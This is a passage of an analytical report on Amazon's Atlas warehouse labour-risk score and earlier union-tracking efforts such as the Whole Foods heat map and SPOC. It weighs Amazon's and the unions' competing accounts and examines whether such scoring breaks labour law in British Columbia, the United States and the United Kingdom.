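The Whole Foods documents suggest that the company expected managers to try to raise the sentiment score, which came from employee surveys. It was "likely to be the first score to improve based on your efforts". The line appears in a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, 445supermag's *Solidarity and diversity* (2020). Such a target can tempt managers to influence the survey answers instead of improving the store, as some Amazon employees say happens with the daily survey. It isn't known whether Amazon judges managers by their Atlas scores.

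### The plan for a union map

Later in 2020 Recode, a technology news site, obtained an 11-page Amazon memo dated that February. In it, staff asked for people and money to combine about 40 data sets on one map, called the geoSPatial Operating Console, or SPOC. The data would come from the employee relations department and two intelligence teams. About half of the data sets concerned unions or employee issues, including mandatory overtime, safety incidents, local union chapters and "union grant money flow patterns". Others covered risks such as crime and the weather.

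Amazon spokesperson Jaci Anderson said that SPOC tracked all kinds of outside events that affect employees' safety, such as storms and power cuts, and did not target unions in particular. A former senior human resources manager at Amazon, who read the memo for Recode, saw SPOC as partly a strategy for avoiding unions, but agreed that it could help in a storm, since Amazon could send orders elsewhere and let warehouse workers stay at home. Both accounts fit the list of data, which includes storm warnings as well as records of union grant money that would be no help in a storm.

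Amazon employees found the memo while looking into a strange email address that belonged to the employee relations team and was subscribed to dozens of internal mailing lists about worker issues and diversity. They linked the address to SPOC and feared that human resources was quietly following their conversations. If they were right, Amazon was already collecting messages between its office staff, as it now collects warehouse workers' posts. Anderson's explanation covers only events outside the company, so it does not explain the mailing lists.

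According to Recode, SPOC would have displayed many kinds of data together and left people to interpret them. Atlas goes further by combining its data into one number. Boguslaw, in the magazine The American Prospect, calls SPOC an "artificial-intelligence platform", but the functions Recode describes are combining data and drawing maps.

### Security analysts and the Pinkertons

In November 2020 Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site, published *Secret Amazon Reports Expose the Company's Surveillance of Labor and Environmental Groups* (Gurley, 2020). It drew on more than two dozen documents from a different part of Amazon, the Global Security Operations Center, which protects the company's staff, buildings and goods. The center's analysts followed unions and environmental groups in Europe, partly through Facebook and Instagram, to anticipate anything that could disrupt deliveries, especially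 between Black Friday and Christmas.

The division kept exact records. One email listed 339 workers on strike in Leipzig in February 2020, or "46.37%" of the expected turnout. Another included the time when two union members handed out leaflets at a warehouse in Amiens. In Italy, analysts noted that 10 of the 51 drivers at one delivery station had joined a union. The employee relations events in Atlas are similar records, with a severity score added.

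Analysts also gave each current and planned site one of five risk ratings, from "negligible" to "critical", in at least four categories. One category covered unions, protests and civil unrest, and others covered crime, cargo crime, and extremism and terrorism. Amazon was therefore assessing unions as a security problem, whereas Atlas treats labour as a subject of its own.

In October 2019 analysts rated DIF4, a warehouse outside Paris, a "moderate" risk and described union campaigns among Amazon's Paris workers as "rare, limited in scope, and ultimately unsuccessful". Two months later workers at DIF4 and a union shut off the power for eight hours, leaving a line of trucks waiting beside the highway. A moderate rating allows for some trouble, but the analysts do not seem to have expected anything so disruptive.

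Amazon spokesperson Lisa Levandowski said this was normal security work for a responsible business, lawful and done with the knowledge of local authorities.

The best-known detail concerns Pinkerton, a detective agency that American employers used against unions in the nineteenth century. According to one of Amazon's reports, Pinkerton operatives were inside a warehouse in Wroclaw, Poland, from 19 to 21 November 2019. They were checking whether somebody was coaching job applicants for interviews, and they found no evidence that recruiters were doing so. The incident had nothing to do with a union, although later accounts often present it as spying on labour activists.

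Reports that Amazon had Pinkerton agents surveil workers who tried to form unions contradict the company's denial. Amazon's Levandowski said that Pinkerton secured valuable shipments, and added, "We do not use our partners to gather intelligence on warehouse workers." Gurley pointed out the conflict in a radio interview, WLRN's *Amazon Reportedly Has Pinkerton Agents Surveil Workers Who Try To Form Unions* (2020).

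An anonymous source who knew the division's work made a more serious allegation to Motherboard. Analysts, the source said, used fake social media profiles to follow the people leading union drives, and read so many of their messages that they learned about the organisers' private lives. Levandowski replied that company policy forbids fake accounts. If the source was right, Amazon was watching individual organisers, and nothing comparable has come to light about Atlas.

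### Did one of these tools become Atlas?

The Whole Foods heat map is the most likely precursor to Atlas. It scored single sites, combined survey results with local conditions and records of union activity, and used higher numbers for lower risk. The method could plausibly have passed from Whole Foods to Atlas, because the planned data sets for SPOC included "Whole Foods Market Activism/Unionization Efforts", and Amazon's employee relations department was to supply part of the data. By early 2020, four years before the Atlas figures, head office staff therefore probably knew how Whole Foods tracked union activity.

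But two teams could easily have built such similar systems independently. Anyone estimating union risk would think of turnover, injuries, survey results and nearby unions, and Business Insider noted that large companies commonly track labour activity. The link between SPOC and Atlas is weaker still, since both could draw on the same employee relations records without sharing any software. A project history, or evidence that the same people built two of the systems, would settle whether they are connected.

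### Facebook groups and the Bessemer study

In *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), Teke Wiggin, a researcher at Northwestern University, studied how Amazon used its technology against the 2021 union drive at BHM1 in Bessemer. Wiggin interviewed 42 Amazon workers and obtained the NLRB's records of the case under the Freedom of Information Act. The records help check what workers remembered, though the interviews give only the workers' side.

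According to the study, Amazon ran a programme that monitored "more than 43 Facebook groups", most of them nominally private, along with websites and Reddit forums. The programme was meant to "capture" posts, including warehouse workers' complaints and plans for strikes or protests, and sort them for possible investigation.

This may be the programme that Motherboard reported in September 2020, in which Amazon monitored dozens of private Facebook groups for Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars. If so, Amazon did not set it up for Bessemer, and the number of groups is weak evidence of how closely it watched workers there. An Amazon spokesperson responded to the study in The Register, a technology news site, according to Northwestern University's *Teke Wiggin in The American Prospect, The Register, and ASA Podcast* (2025).

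Atlas also follows Reddit and sorts complaints by theme. Most Reddit forums are open to anyone, but people in a private Facebook group have some reason to think their employer isn't reading. Reporters have not named private groups among Atlas's inputs. The older programme picked out posts for investigation, which could lead to the people who wrote them, whereas Amazon says it uses Atlas only at site level.

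The rest of the study covers what Amazon did after the drive began. Amazon sent workers anti-union messages on the devices that direct their work and on the phone app they need for shifts and pay. It also sent questions to their devices that workers believed were meant to find out how they felt about the union. Amazon's daily survey questions appear on workstation devices too, so workers might well suspect that those have the same purpose.

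Wiggin's most useful idea for understanding Atlas is "algorithmic slack-cutting". During the Bessemer campaign, Amazon eased its enforcement of automated quotas, stopped automatic dismissals for missing them, and sent human resources staff onto the floor to deal with complaints. These changes were real improvements for workers, but they were also a way to weaken the case for a union. Boguslaw points out that Amazon could tighten the rules again after the vote.

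Amazon's claim that Atlas shows where workers need support could be tested in the same way. Its explanation would look stronger if it fixed the problems at a high-risk warehouse and kept them fixed after the risk had passed, and the unions' explanation would look stronger if conditions worsened again once the union had gone. Nobody has published the records needed for this test.

### Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University

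*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares Amazon with two other American employers that faced union campaigns. It draws on 142 documents, 58 of them about Amazon, and sorts the uses of technology found in them into the four tactics in its title.

| Tactic | Amazon | Starbucks | Boston University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance: tracking workers or inferring what they will do | The Whole Foods heat map | Media relations staff tracked likes and comments on union posts | Graduate workers had to confirm online each week that they were not on strike |
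| Spacing: keeping workers from talking to one another | Cameras and software kept workers apart | Managers moved union supporters between stores | The university did not give the union workers' contact details |
| Screaming: flooding workers with the employer's message | Phone notifications, some in the middle of the night | Mass texts | Repeated emails |
| Scabbing: using technology to replace strikers | Moving orders to other sites, hiring drivers through the Flex app | Finding replacements through a digital hiring system | Course software that made it easier for others to take over classes |

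The study is best read as a catalogue of what workers, journalists and labour officials have reported. Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements and openly write in support of unions. Reiber also took part in the organising at Boston University. The researchers chose employers where earlier reports had described technology as important, so their results can't show how common these tactics are.

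Starbucks and the university monitored campaigns that were already public. Amazon is the only employer in the case studies described as having a tool meant to predict where the next campaign would start.

Reiber and colleagues argue that such predictions let Amazon act before organisers have built up support, so it is "no surprise" that Amazon rarely faces a union election. They suggest that the company could raise turnover at a risky site or offer temporary concessions. These are reasonable guesses, but the study has no example of a risk score leading to either. Weak labour law and high turnover could explain why elections are rare, even without forecasting.

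Amazon's response to a strike in 2024 suggests another use for Atlas. When workers at five delivery stations and three fulfilment centres went on strike before Christmas that year, Amazon said that packages would arrive on time because it could move orders from one hub to another. If Amazon knew which warehouses might strike, it could plan the rerouting in advance, and the strike would cost it less. This use would fit the name "Labor Continuity Score". It would not require Amazon to prevent any union drives, but it would still weaken the workers' bargaining position. No known document describes Amazon using Atlas this way.

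### Bessemer and Staten Island

Workers at Bessemer voted 1,798 to 738 against joining the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union in the count of April 2021. In *Crushing Unions, by Any Means Necessary*, John Logan, a labour scholar who observed the NLRB's hearings, writes that the union applied in November 2020 to represent 1,500 workers at a warehouse it knew had 2,200 to 2,300. Amazon then hired so many people that the number eligible to vote grew to 5,867.

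Logan argues that Amazon hired far more workers than its yearly hiring before Christmas and the normal growth of a new warehouse would explain, since similar warehouses had much smaller workforces. The union collected about 3,000 membership cards, but only 738 votes for it were counted. Some of the signers had since left, and Amazon's lawyers successfully challenged more than 500 other ballots, many of them probably for the union.

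Amazon also brought in 29 employee relations specialists, none of whom regularly worked at Bessemer, so its practice of sending in outside teams predates the Atlas documents. Just before the postal vote, the US Postal Service installed a mailbox outside the warehouse at Amazon's request, and Amazon put a tent with its campaign slogans around it. Some workers thought Amazon was running the election. Amazon denied any wrongdoing, but the NLRB ordered a second vote, and the mailbox was a central reason.

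The union did not win the second vote, in 2022, either. Both sides contested that result for years, which led to an order for a third election that still had no date as of Reiber and colleagues' 2026 study. The 2021 result can't prove that Amazon's surveillance and discipline system is "highly effective", though Boguslaw writes that it does. Amazon was also hiring heavily, holding thousands of compulsory meetings and telling workers to vote no, and the result does not show how much any one of these mattered.

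At JFK8, by contrast, the independent Amazon Labor Union, which has since joined the Teamsters, won the 2022 vote. The NLRB rejected Amazon's objections to the election, but Amazon refused to accept the result and has argued in court that the board is unconstitutional. In April 2026 the board ordered Amazon to bargain, but the deadlock continued. Rosenblum wrote in September that it had lasted four and a half years.

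Amazon fired several senior managers at JFK8 after the vote, including some who had been responsible for its response to the union drive. The Economic Policy Institute's *Corporate union busting in plain sight* interprets this as a warning to managers elsewhere. Amazon may have had other reasons, but managers who saw the firings as a warning would care a great deal about keeping a warehouse's labour score high, whatever Amazon teaches them about listening to workers.

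The institute, a research group that favours stronger labour rights, also counted nearly 350 open or settled charges of unfair labour practices against Amazon, its subsidiaries and its delivery contractors by January 2025. A charge is an accusation that anyone can file, so the number is a better measure of how widespread the conflict is than of how often Amazon has broken the law.

### Coventry and Quebec

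Amazon workers in Coventry voted on union recognition in July 2024, eighteen months after the first strike there. Breese also dates the vote to July 2024 but says it came six months after the strike, which would put it in July 2023.

The GMB lost the ballot by 28 votes, so 15 people changing their minds would have reversed the result. Even a small effect from Amazon's conduct could have decided it. The union and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and justice, accuse the company of "dirty tricks", including mass hiring. The GMB announced a legal challenge after the vote. It had already brought a claim over QR codes at the warehouse, which it said were meant to get workers to leave the union. The outcome of these claims is unclear, and Amazon still does not recognise the GMB at Coventry.

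The hiring accusation at Coventry resembles what happened at Bessemer and at YVR2 in Delta. The evidence is strongest for YVR2, where the British Columbia labour board found that Amazon had deliberately enlarged the workforce. At Bessemer the growth is well documented but the motive is disputed, and at Coventry the accusation is unproven. If Amazon did hire to dilute union support in all three places, an early warning from a system like Atlas would help it, because new employees have that effect only if they arrive before the cards or votes are counted.

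Amazon closed warehouses in Quebec in 2025, soon after workers at one of them had become the first at any Amazon site in Canada to unionise. At least 1,700 people lost permanent jobs. *Amazon sends clear signal to workers* (Brodeur and Vaugrante, 2025), an article by two members of the charity Oxfam, reports that Amazon offered up to 14 weeks' pay and planned to hand its deliveries to local contractors. Amazon said the change would save customers money and denied any connection with the union.

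Brodeur and Vaugrante suspect that the company wanted to warn workers elsewhere. The timing and the use of contractors partly support this. Using contractors leaves Amazon with no delivery workforce of its own in the province for a union to organise. But closing every warehouse in a province is an expensive way to get rid of a union at one of them, and Amazon may have chosen contractors because they were cheaper. No known document connects the decision with the union or with a labour score.

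## How have Amazon, the unions and lawyers responded?

Amazon says Atlas measures buildings, not people, and shows where workers need help. The GMB, Unifor and a worker at the Coventry warehouse say the company is looking for unions in order to stop them. Nobody has denied that Atlas exists or that Amazon scores its warehouses. Amazon's own documents fit its description of the score well, but only parts of them fit the purpose it gives.

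### Amazon's two statements

Amazon defended its training in June 2026 and Atlas itself in October. In June, spokesperson Brad Glasser told Sagan that Amazon believes "working directly together is the best answer for our employees". He added that decisions to have a union or not should be "equally protected". These statements defend what Amazon tells its workers about unions, but none of Glasser's reported remarks explains why the company ranks its warehouses by union risk.

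In September Amazon did not answer Rosenblum's request for comment on Atlas. It first explained the system publicly in Breese's article of 16 October. An unnamed spokesperson rejected the description of Atlas as "individual employee monitoring or surveillance" and said, "This is site/building level activity only." The spokesperson said Amazon does not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership, or any personal data. Amazon also denied using Atlas to monitor dissent. The spokesperson said Atlas is meant to "help us understand where associates need more support" and to make sure the company deals with the issues they raise.

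Novara Media reports a broader denial, that Amazon does not use Atlas to counter union activity. But Novara took its quotations from openDemocracy, where the denial is about dissent. Amazon's statement, as Breese reports it, does not deny a connection between Atlas and unions.

### What the critics object to

The GMB said Amazon had urgent questions to answer, above all whether it uses Atlas or anything similar in Britain. GMB organiser Rachel Fagan said that if it does, "the British public deserve to know". The spreadsheets show that Amazon scored two British warehouses in 2024, which is a partial answer. The spokesperson did not tell Breese that Amazon had since stopped.

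Fagan also told Breese that with Atlas, Amazon's surveillance "becomes more personal". Atlas scores a whole building, but it draws on what people think of their managers, their breaks and their pay. Many of them would consider those opinions more private than how fast they work, which is all Amazon records with the scanners it already uses to time each worker to the second.

Hylton told Breese that the interference is "not right in a democracy". He said an employer who monitors workers' decision about a union undermines it "deliberately and willfully". Managers could do this by using what they learn to campaign against the union. Workers might also stop posting complaints because they know what Amazon does with them.

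Self-censorship of this kind was unlikely while workers had never heard of Atlas. Rosenblum compares Amazon's warehouses to the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch every prisoner. The design depends on prisoners knowing that someone may be watching, so the comparison fits the scanners better than it fits Atlas, which Hylton learned about from his union. It may fit Atlas better now that some workers know about the system. If workers become more guarded, the scores will become less reliable.

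Unifor's Justin Gniposky makes the harshest accusation, saying in Rosenblum's article that Amazon "sees workers as property" and treats the right to unionise as "a threat to be managed and then eliminated". Amazon writes about labour "threats" in the documents, and Sagan found that it calls unions "potentially disruptive". But nothing in the published passages treats workers as property, and in them Amazon writes about reducing risks, not eliminating the right to unionise.

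Gniposky had earlier told Sagan that Amazon was training managers to "manipulate, harass workers" into deciding against a union. "Manipulate" fairly describes some of the advice, such as showing sympathy to lower a worker's resistance to argument. But the slides forbid threats and interrogation, so "harass" describes them poorly. The labour board did, however, find Amazon's actual campaign in Delta intimidating.

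Press objects that Amazon trains managers to treat workers with care and empathy, but also turns what those workers tell it into measures of labour risk. Fong, whom Press quotes, calls the result "manipulative and mathematical". The objection would apply even if Amazon removed every name from the data, because a worker who reports a broken fan to get it replaced has not agreed to help the company estimate the chance of a union.

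### A lawyer's view of "better" scores

Amazon describes higher scores as "better", and Michael Newman, the Leigh Day lawyer, concluded from this that the company thinks "the union is bad". The word alone doesn't prove his conclusion, because the labour score also covers walkouts and stoppages, which even an employer with no objection to unions would want to avoid. The high severity grade for card signing is better evidence, because card signing doesn't reduce Amazon's output.

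Newman also called the documents "a very different story" from Amazon's past assurances that it does not try to prevent workers from joining a union. Amazon has given such assurances for years. In the 2020 Recode article *Leaked confidential Amazon memo reveals new software to track unions*, spokesperson Jaci Anderson said the company respected employees' "right to join, form or not to join a labor union". In its human rights report, Amazon says it respects and supports the international standards on freedom of association and collective bargaining.

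Amazon can respect workers' right to unionise while hoping they don't use it, which is roughly the position in Glasser's June statement. The documents show that Amazon prefers them not to unionise, and Glasser's word "equally" is hard to reconcile with a score that improves as a union becomes less likely. But the documents are weaker evidence that Amazon interfered with the right to unionise. The labour board's findings about Delta are much stronger evidence of that.

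### Who has not commented

General searches up to early December 2026 found no statement about Atlas from the Teamsters, Foxglove, legislators, regulators or investors, though such searches can easily miss remarks the press didn't report. The Teamsters' apparent silence is the most surprising, because Amazon lists the union by name at two Tier 1 warehouses, SWF1 and DDT6.

Foxglove, the non-profit that supported the GMB over Coventry, had criticised Amazon before the Atlas documents came out. Its director, Rosa Curling, said in GMB's *Amazon faces legal challenge over workers' rights revelations* that everyone in Britain has the right to join a union, and that in Coventry Amazon had "driven a bright orange truck through that basic British right".

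Andersson (2026), in *Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* ("How does Amazon monitor its employees?"), describes a visit by members of the European Parliament to an Amazon warehouse. They learned little and could only guess at how the company puts pressure on its staff and fights unions. There is no known Atlas site in the European Union for them to inspect.

### How the denial compares with the documents

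The score and the tier describe a building, as Amazon says, and none of the published spreadsheet entries names a worker. But the word "only" goes too far, because the system starts from what individuals write, and the "deep dive" Amazon offers managers might single out a group as small as a dozen people at the receiving dock. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether the deep dive has a minimum group size, like the four-person limit on its survey results.

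Amazon's statement that it does not track individuals' opinions, affiliations or union membership is harder to check, because it depends largely on what "track" means. Amazon evidently collects individual opinions through surveys, but it may only add up the answers without following any named person from month to month, which most people would not call tracking. Amazon could also log the card-signing attempt at DDT6 without keeping a list of who signed, and no published passage contains such a list.

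But the spokesperson's statement covered the whole company, not just Atlas. Employee relations staff are trained to find out who is willing to listen to Amazon's views on unions. If they write this down, the company has a record of individuals' attitudes, whether or not it is entered into Atlas.

Amazon's denial about dissent is its weakest claim. Dissent ordinarily includes protests and groups of workers taking demands to management, and Amazon records both as high-severity events. Amazon also measured how negative the comments on its message board were, which required monitoring what workers were unhappy about. Breese had used the word "dissent" for what workers post on social media and the message board, and the spokesperson may have meant that Amazon does not seek out critics.

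Amazon may use Atlas to support workers, but that explanation is incomplete. Amazon tells its managers that Atlas is a way to evaluate "emerging workforce issues, labour union targets, and internal or external labour threats". "Emerging workforce issues" fits the spokesperson's explanation, since it could cover a bad supervisor or a shortage of scanners. "Labour union targets" most likely means warehouses that unions are trying to organise, not unions that Amazon means to attack. The "internal" threats are presumably workers who organise, like the "internal activists" at LDJ5, and the "external" ones are unions. The spokesperson mentioned workers' issues but not the other two subjects, which both concern organised labour.

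Amazon's list of uses for the tiers also emphasizes risks to the company, and the quoted part does not mention what workers need. The Tier 1 rule depends on union activity, not on how unhappy workers are, so it fits the spokesperson's explanation poorly.

Amazon previously described sending its rapid response team to YVR2 as support, but the labour board found that the union drive there was a factor in the decision. The finding concerns one warehouse and not Atlas, but it is a good reason not to rely on Amazon's word alone.

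### How both sides can be partly right

Workers at SOR3 in Portland, a Tier 2 warehouse, were complaining about the women's restrooms. If a manager saw this in the spreadsheet and had the restrooms repaired, Amazon could truthfully say it had used Atlas to find where workers needed support, and a union could truthfully say Amazon had used a system for measuring union risk to remove a reason for organising.

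A warehouse with restrooms as bad as SOR3's but no sign of a union should get them repaired just as quickly if Amazon mainly wants to find workers who need support, but could wait longer if Amazon mainly wants to avoid unions.

A researcher with enough records could test this. Suppose 40 warehouses report the same fault, 20 in Tier 2 and 20 in Tier 5, and within a month managers fix it at 16 of the Tier 2 sites and 5 of the Tier 5 sites. That gap would be hard to explain by need alone. The researcher would have to compare warehouses with similar numbers of complaints, because complaints probably lower the score, so Tier 2 sites would usually have more to fix.

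Other records would help to settle the disagreement more directly.

| Amazon's records | What would support Amazon | What would support the unions |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in the formula | Injuries, heat and complaints affect the score most | Card signing and nearby union drives affect it most |
| The data fields that Atlas stores | No names or employee numbers, and a minimum size for any group that managers can see | Posts linked to their authors, or searches that narrow to a handful of people |
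| The list of staff who receive the scores | Mostly people responsible for safety, equipment and supervision | Mostly people who run campaigns against unions |
| The "standard actions" for each tier | Repairs, better supervision and extra staff where workers are overstretched | Meetings and talking points about unions |

Amazon has an understandable reason to keep the formula private, since organisers could use it to avoid notice, but it has less reason to withhold the list of data fields. If the spokesperson is right that Atlas contains no personal data, publishing that list would largely answer the accusation that Amazon spies on individuals, without revealing which warehouses worry the company.

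In July 2026, before the press had named Atlas, EPIC proposed that the NLRB require employers to disclose all workplace surveillance. Such a rule might force Amazon to reveal what information it collects in its American warehouses. It might not cover the instructions for each tier, which are the best evidence of what Amazon wants managers to do with a score.

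## Does scoring warehouses for union risk break labour law?

Scoring a warehouse for union risk is probably legal under current law in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. Amazon takes a bigger legal risk when its managers act on a score, even if they do what workers asked for. No court or labour board is known to have ruled on Atlas, and by early December 2026 nobody had reported a new complaint about it in any of the three countries.

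Labour law mostly governs how employers treat workers. In a typical case, a manager has threatened, questioned or rewarded someone, whereas a risk score kept at head office has no effect by itself on workers who don't know about it. American law comes closest to treating the collection of information as a wrong in itself, because an employer can break it just by spying on union activity.

In May 2026, the British Columbia Labour Relations Board refused to consider the training documents because they fell outside the scope of Unifor's complaints, so a new complaint could focus on the training and the scores. Filing one requires a form and a C$100 fee, according to the board's public guide, *Unfair labour practices*.

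### British Columbia

Section 6 of British Columbia's *Labour Relations Code* (1996) forbids employers to "interfere with the formation, selection or administration of a trade union". It also bars them from using threats, penalties, promises, pay rises or changes in working conditions to induce workers to stay out of a union. Section 9 bans anyone from using coercion or intimidation that could reasonably affect a worker's decision about joining.

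None of these sections mentions surveillance, so a union would have to argue that scoring a warehouse is a form of interference. The board's guide offers little support for that, because its examples of coercion involve someone speaking to workers or dealing with them directly. They include a manager asking employees whether they had signed cards, an employer phoning people at home to ask how they would vote, and a supervisor telling a crew that the plant would move abroad if the union got in.

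A union could make more use of the board's warning, in the same guide, that an employer who acts on an anti-union motive will generally commit an unfair labour practice, even if the same act would otherwise be permissible. The warning comes in a discussion of dismissal and discipline, and the board might not extend it to a calculation that no worker ever sees. The warning would matter more if Amazon changed a warehouse's staffing because of a score.

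Section 8 protects an employer's right to state facts, or opinions "reasonably held with respect to the employer's business". According to the guide, this lets an employer correct inaccurate claims and pass on neutral information. Section 8 did not protect Amazon's barrage of messages at YVR2, but it would help the company defend a single poster or a manager's remarks. This protection for speech is irrelevant to whether the company may collect workers' posts.

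Amazon's better defence of Atlas is that employers may make changes "reasonably necessary for the proper conduct" of the business. A delivery company has an obvious reason to want to know where work might stop. That reason justifies predicting strikes and walkouts more than it justifies predicting card signing, which doesn't stop work.

The burden of proof would favour Amazon in a complaint about the scoring itself. The employer has to show that it did not break the law when the complaint is about dismissal, discipline or discrimination against union supporters, but in other complaints of interference the union has to prove its case. That would be difficult for a union that had the appendix on Atlas but did not have the formula, the names of those who received the scores, or any message in which someone acted on a score.

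### The United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to organise, bargain collectively and act together for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labour practice for an employer to interfere with those rights or coerce employees who use them. Section 8(c) lets employers argue against unions as long as they don't threaten reprisals or promise benefits.

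Workers don't need a union to have section 7 rights. Two people who complain together about the heat are usually protected, as are workers who march on a manager's office. Much of what Amazon logs as employee relations events is therefore legally protected activity in the United States. Recording it is not automatically illegal, but Amazon can't dismiss the records as ordinary business data.

An employer may watch union activity that takes place openly on or near its property, such as people handing out leaflets at the gate. Watching becomes unlawful surveillance when the employer does something out of the ordinary. In *Aladdin Gaming* (2005), the NLRB looked at how long the managers watched, how close they stood and whether they did anything else coercive while watching.

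An employer can also break the law by creating an "impression of surveillance", which happens when a reasonable employee would conclude from what the employer said or did that it was watching union activities. A manager who mentions what happened at last night's union meeting may create that impression even if a worker volunteered the information.

On 2 July 2026, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against Amazon in *Amazon.com Services Inc. and Connor Vincent Spence*. The case concerned events in 2021 at JFK8 on Staten Island and a neighbouring delivery station, soon after workers formed the Amazon Labor Union. The board upheld a judge's finding that a contracted security guard had stopped an employee from distributing union literature, taken the literature away and watched the employee's union activities. It also found that another guard, about a week later, had created the impression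 that Amazon was watching union activities. The board held Amazon responsible for both guards' conduct because they were its agents.

Those violations involved guards dealing with workers face to face, so the ruling is only distantly relevant to a score compiled out of workers' sight. It does show how slowly the law works, since the guards acted in May 2021, the judge ruled in November 2023 and the board took until July 2026. The remedy is mostly a notice that Amazon must post for 60 days, plus back pay for one worker whom managers sent home early in retaliation for supporting the union. The board upheld the dismissal of a claim over that worker's later firing.

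In the same case, the judge found that Bradley Moss, a labour relations consultant for Amazon, had solicited grievances at JFK8 in May 2021 and promised to remedy them. Amazon did not challenge that finding before the board. If an employer starts asking for complaints during a union drive, employees can infer that it will fix them and that they don't need a union. The NLRB treats this implied promise as unlawful unless the employer rebuts the inference. An employer that has always asked for complaints may continue in the same way, but must not step up its efforts because of the drive.

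Amazon has a good argument that the VOA board and the daily survey are established practice if they were in use at a warehouse before anyone there began to organise. A new round of listening sessions in the week after a labour score fell would be harder to defend.

#### The withdrawn memo

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel and chief prosecutor, issued a memo on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. She urged the board to presume a violation where an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from using section 7 rights. An employer could respond by showing a business need. Even if that need outweighed workers' rights, she wanted the employer to disclose the technology, its reasons for using it and how it used the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

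This would have only partly fit Atlas. A score can hardly deter workers from union activity if they don't know about it, although a prosecutor could have argued that the scanners, cameras and message-board analysis together had that effect. The disclosure requirement would have mattered more, since Amazon's workers learned of Atlas from reporters and unions.

The acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025 along with many others. The withdrawal did not legalize any monitoring, because the board had never adopted Abruzzo's test, and the older rules on surveillance still apply. But a novel case against Atlas would need a general counsel willing to bring it. The general counsel decides which charges go to a hearing, and workers whose charges are rejected generally can't take them to court instead.

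The board's present members also look unlikely to adopt a broad new rule, such as EPIC's proposal to treat algorithmic management as an unfair labour practice. Two of the three members who decided the Staten Island case said they would be open to reconsidering an earlier expansion of the board's remedies, but they applied it because there was no three-member majority to overrule it.

A charge based only on the 2024 scores may also soon be too late. A charge must normally reach the NLRB within six months of the conduct, though that period does not start until the person complaining has clear notice of the conduct. The 2024 scores became public between June and September 2026. If Amazon still scores its American warehouses every month, a union could file a charge over a recent score.

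### The United Kingdom

In Britain, workers can bring specific claims under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, but the law has no general ban on interfering with the formation of a union and no equivalent of the American rule against creating an impression of surveillance.

Under section 146, an employer must not subject a worker to a detriment, meaning a disadvantage at work, for the sole or main purpose of deterring or penalising union membership or activities. The worker must suffer the detriment "as an individual". A low labour score for a whole building doesn't obviously harm anyone in it, so it would rarely support a claim by itself. But if Amazon moved a GMB member to a worse shift after a score fell, the company would have to show the purpose of the move.

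Amazon's description of higher scores as "better" might matter in Britain. An employer may prefer to have no union, but a tribunal could consider that preference when deciding why a manager moved a worker.

The Act's ban on offers meant to keep workers out of a union does not apply to Atlas itself, because compiling a score does not involve making an offer. Section 145B, which forbids certain offers that would bypass collective bargaining, does not apply for the same reason. That section protects members of a union that is seeking recognition as well as members of a recognised union.

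In a recognition ballot, an employer also must not pay workers to vote a certain way, pressure them to reveal how they will vote, threaten them, or use "undue influence". These rules would do little to help the GMB at Coventry for now. A union that loses a statutory ballot normally has to wait three years before applying again for the same group of workers, which means until July 2027 at Coventry.

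The 2010 blacklisting regulations look more promising because they deal directly with information. They followed the discovery of a secret file on more than 3,000 construction workers, which building companies had used to vet applicants. The regulations forbid anyone to compile or use a list if it gives details of union members or activists and is meant to help employers discriminate against them. A ranking of warehouses doesn't meet the first condition because it contains no details of people. A file naming "internal activists" would meet it, and a plan to refuse them promotion would meet the second.

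Since February 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 has strengthened strikers' protection against dismissal. It also lets ministers widen the blacklisting regulations, which the government plans to do in 2027. Before taking office, the Labour Party promised to outlaw the use of predictive technology for blacklisting. Depending on their wording, new regulations could cover software that predicts which workers are likely to join a union. They would be less likely to cover a system that predicts only which warehouses will unionise.

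The Act also makes it harder for an employer to dilute a union's support by hiring after the union applies for recognition, because the new workers would not count. The government scheduled the changes to the recognition process for April 2026. An employer that wanted to dilute support would then have to hire before the application, so early warning of a union drive would become more useful.

### Three ways of using Atlas

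Three hypothetical cases show how much depends on what Amazon does with the information. The table gives the likely answers under labour law alone.

| Amazon's action | British Columbia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a warehouse from public Reddit posts | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but open to challenge | Lawful |
| Sends a response team to a low-scoring warehouse | Depends on the motive and on what the team does | Depends mainly on what the team does | Usually lawful |
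| Fixes a complaint because the score fell | Unlawful if it changes working conditions to keep workers out of a union | Risky once Amazon knows of or suspects a drive | Usually lawful |

### Scoring a warehouse from Reddit posts

Suppose workers at one warehouse post under pseudonyms on a public Reddit forum to complain about their breaks and discuss signing union cards. Amazon's software copies the thread and lowers the warehouse's labour score, but managers take no further action.

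In the United States, Amazon would argue that it had only read what anybody could read, like a manager who walks past leafleters at the gate. A union's best reply is that Amazon also created a record by copying threads, sorting them by site and keeping the results for months. In *F.W. Woolworth* (1993), the NLRB held that photographing or filming open union activity without good reason can be unlawful even where watching it would be lawful, because a record makes people fear later reprisals.

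Photographing workers is an imperfect comparison for reading their forum posts, because workers know when someone points a camera at them and a photograph usually shows who they are. Secrecy would not necessarily protect Amazon, since American decisions have sometimes condemned spying that workers did not know about. But those cases usually involved informers or other deliberate spying on unions. Amazon probably has the stronger argument if the forum is public and the company doesn't try to find out who wrote the posts.

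Amazon would lose much of that advantage if it used a fake account to enter a private group, or traced a username to an employee. A manager could also turn lawful reading into a violation by telling workers, "We saw what you wrote on Reddit." News reports about Atlas probably don't create an unlawful impression of surveillance, because the impression has to come from the employer.

In British Columbia, the lack of contact with workers would make interference hard to prove. That might change if the union found an instruction to search Reddit for signs of card signing so that managers could stop the drive. The instruction would be evidence of an anti-union motive, and the board would have to decide whether gathering information for that purpose is itself interference or only preparation for it.

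In Britain, the posts would raise a labour law problem only if Amazon used them against particular workers or to compile a list of union supporters. Data protection law governs whether Amazon may process the posts at all.

### Sending in a response team

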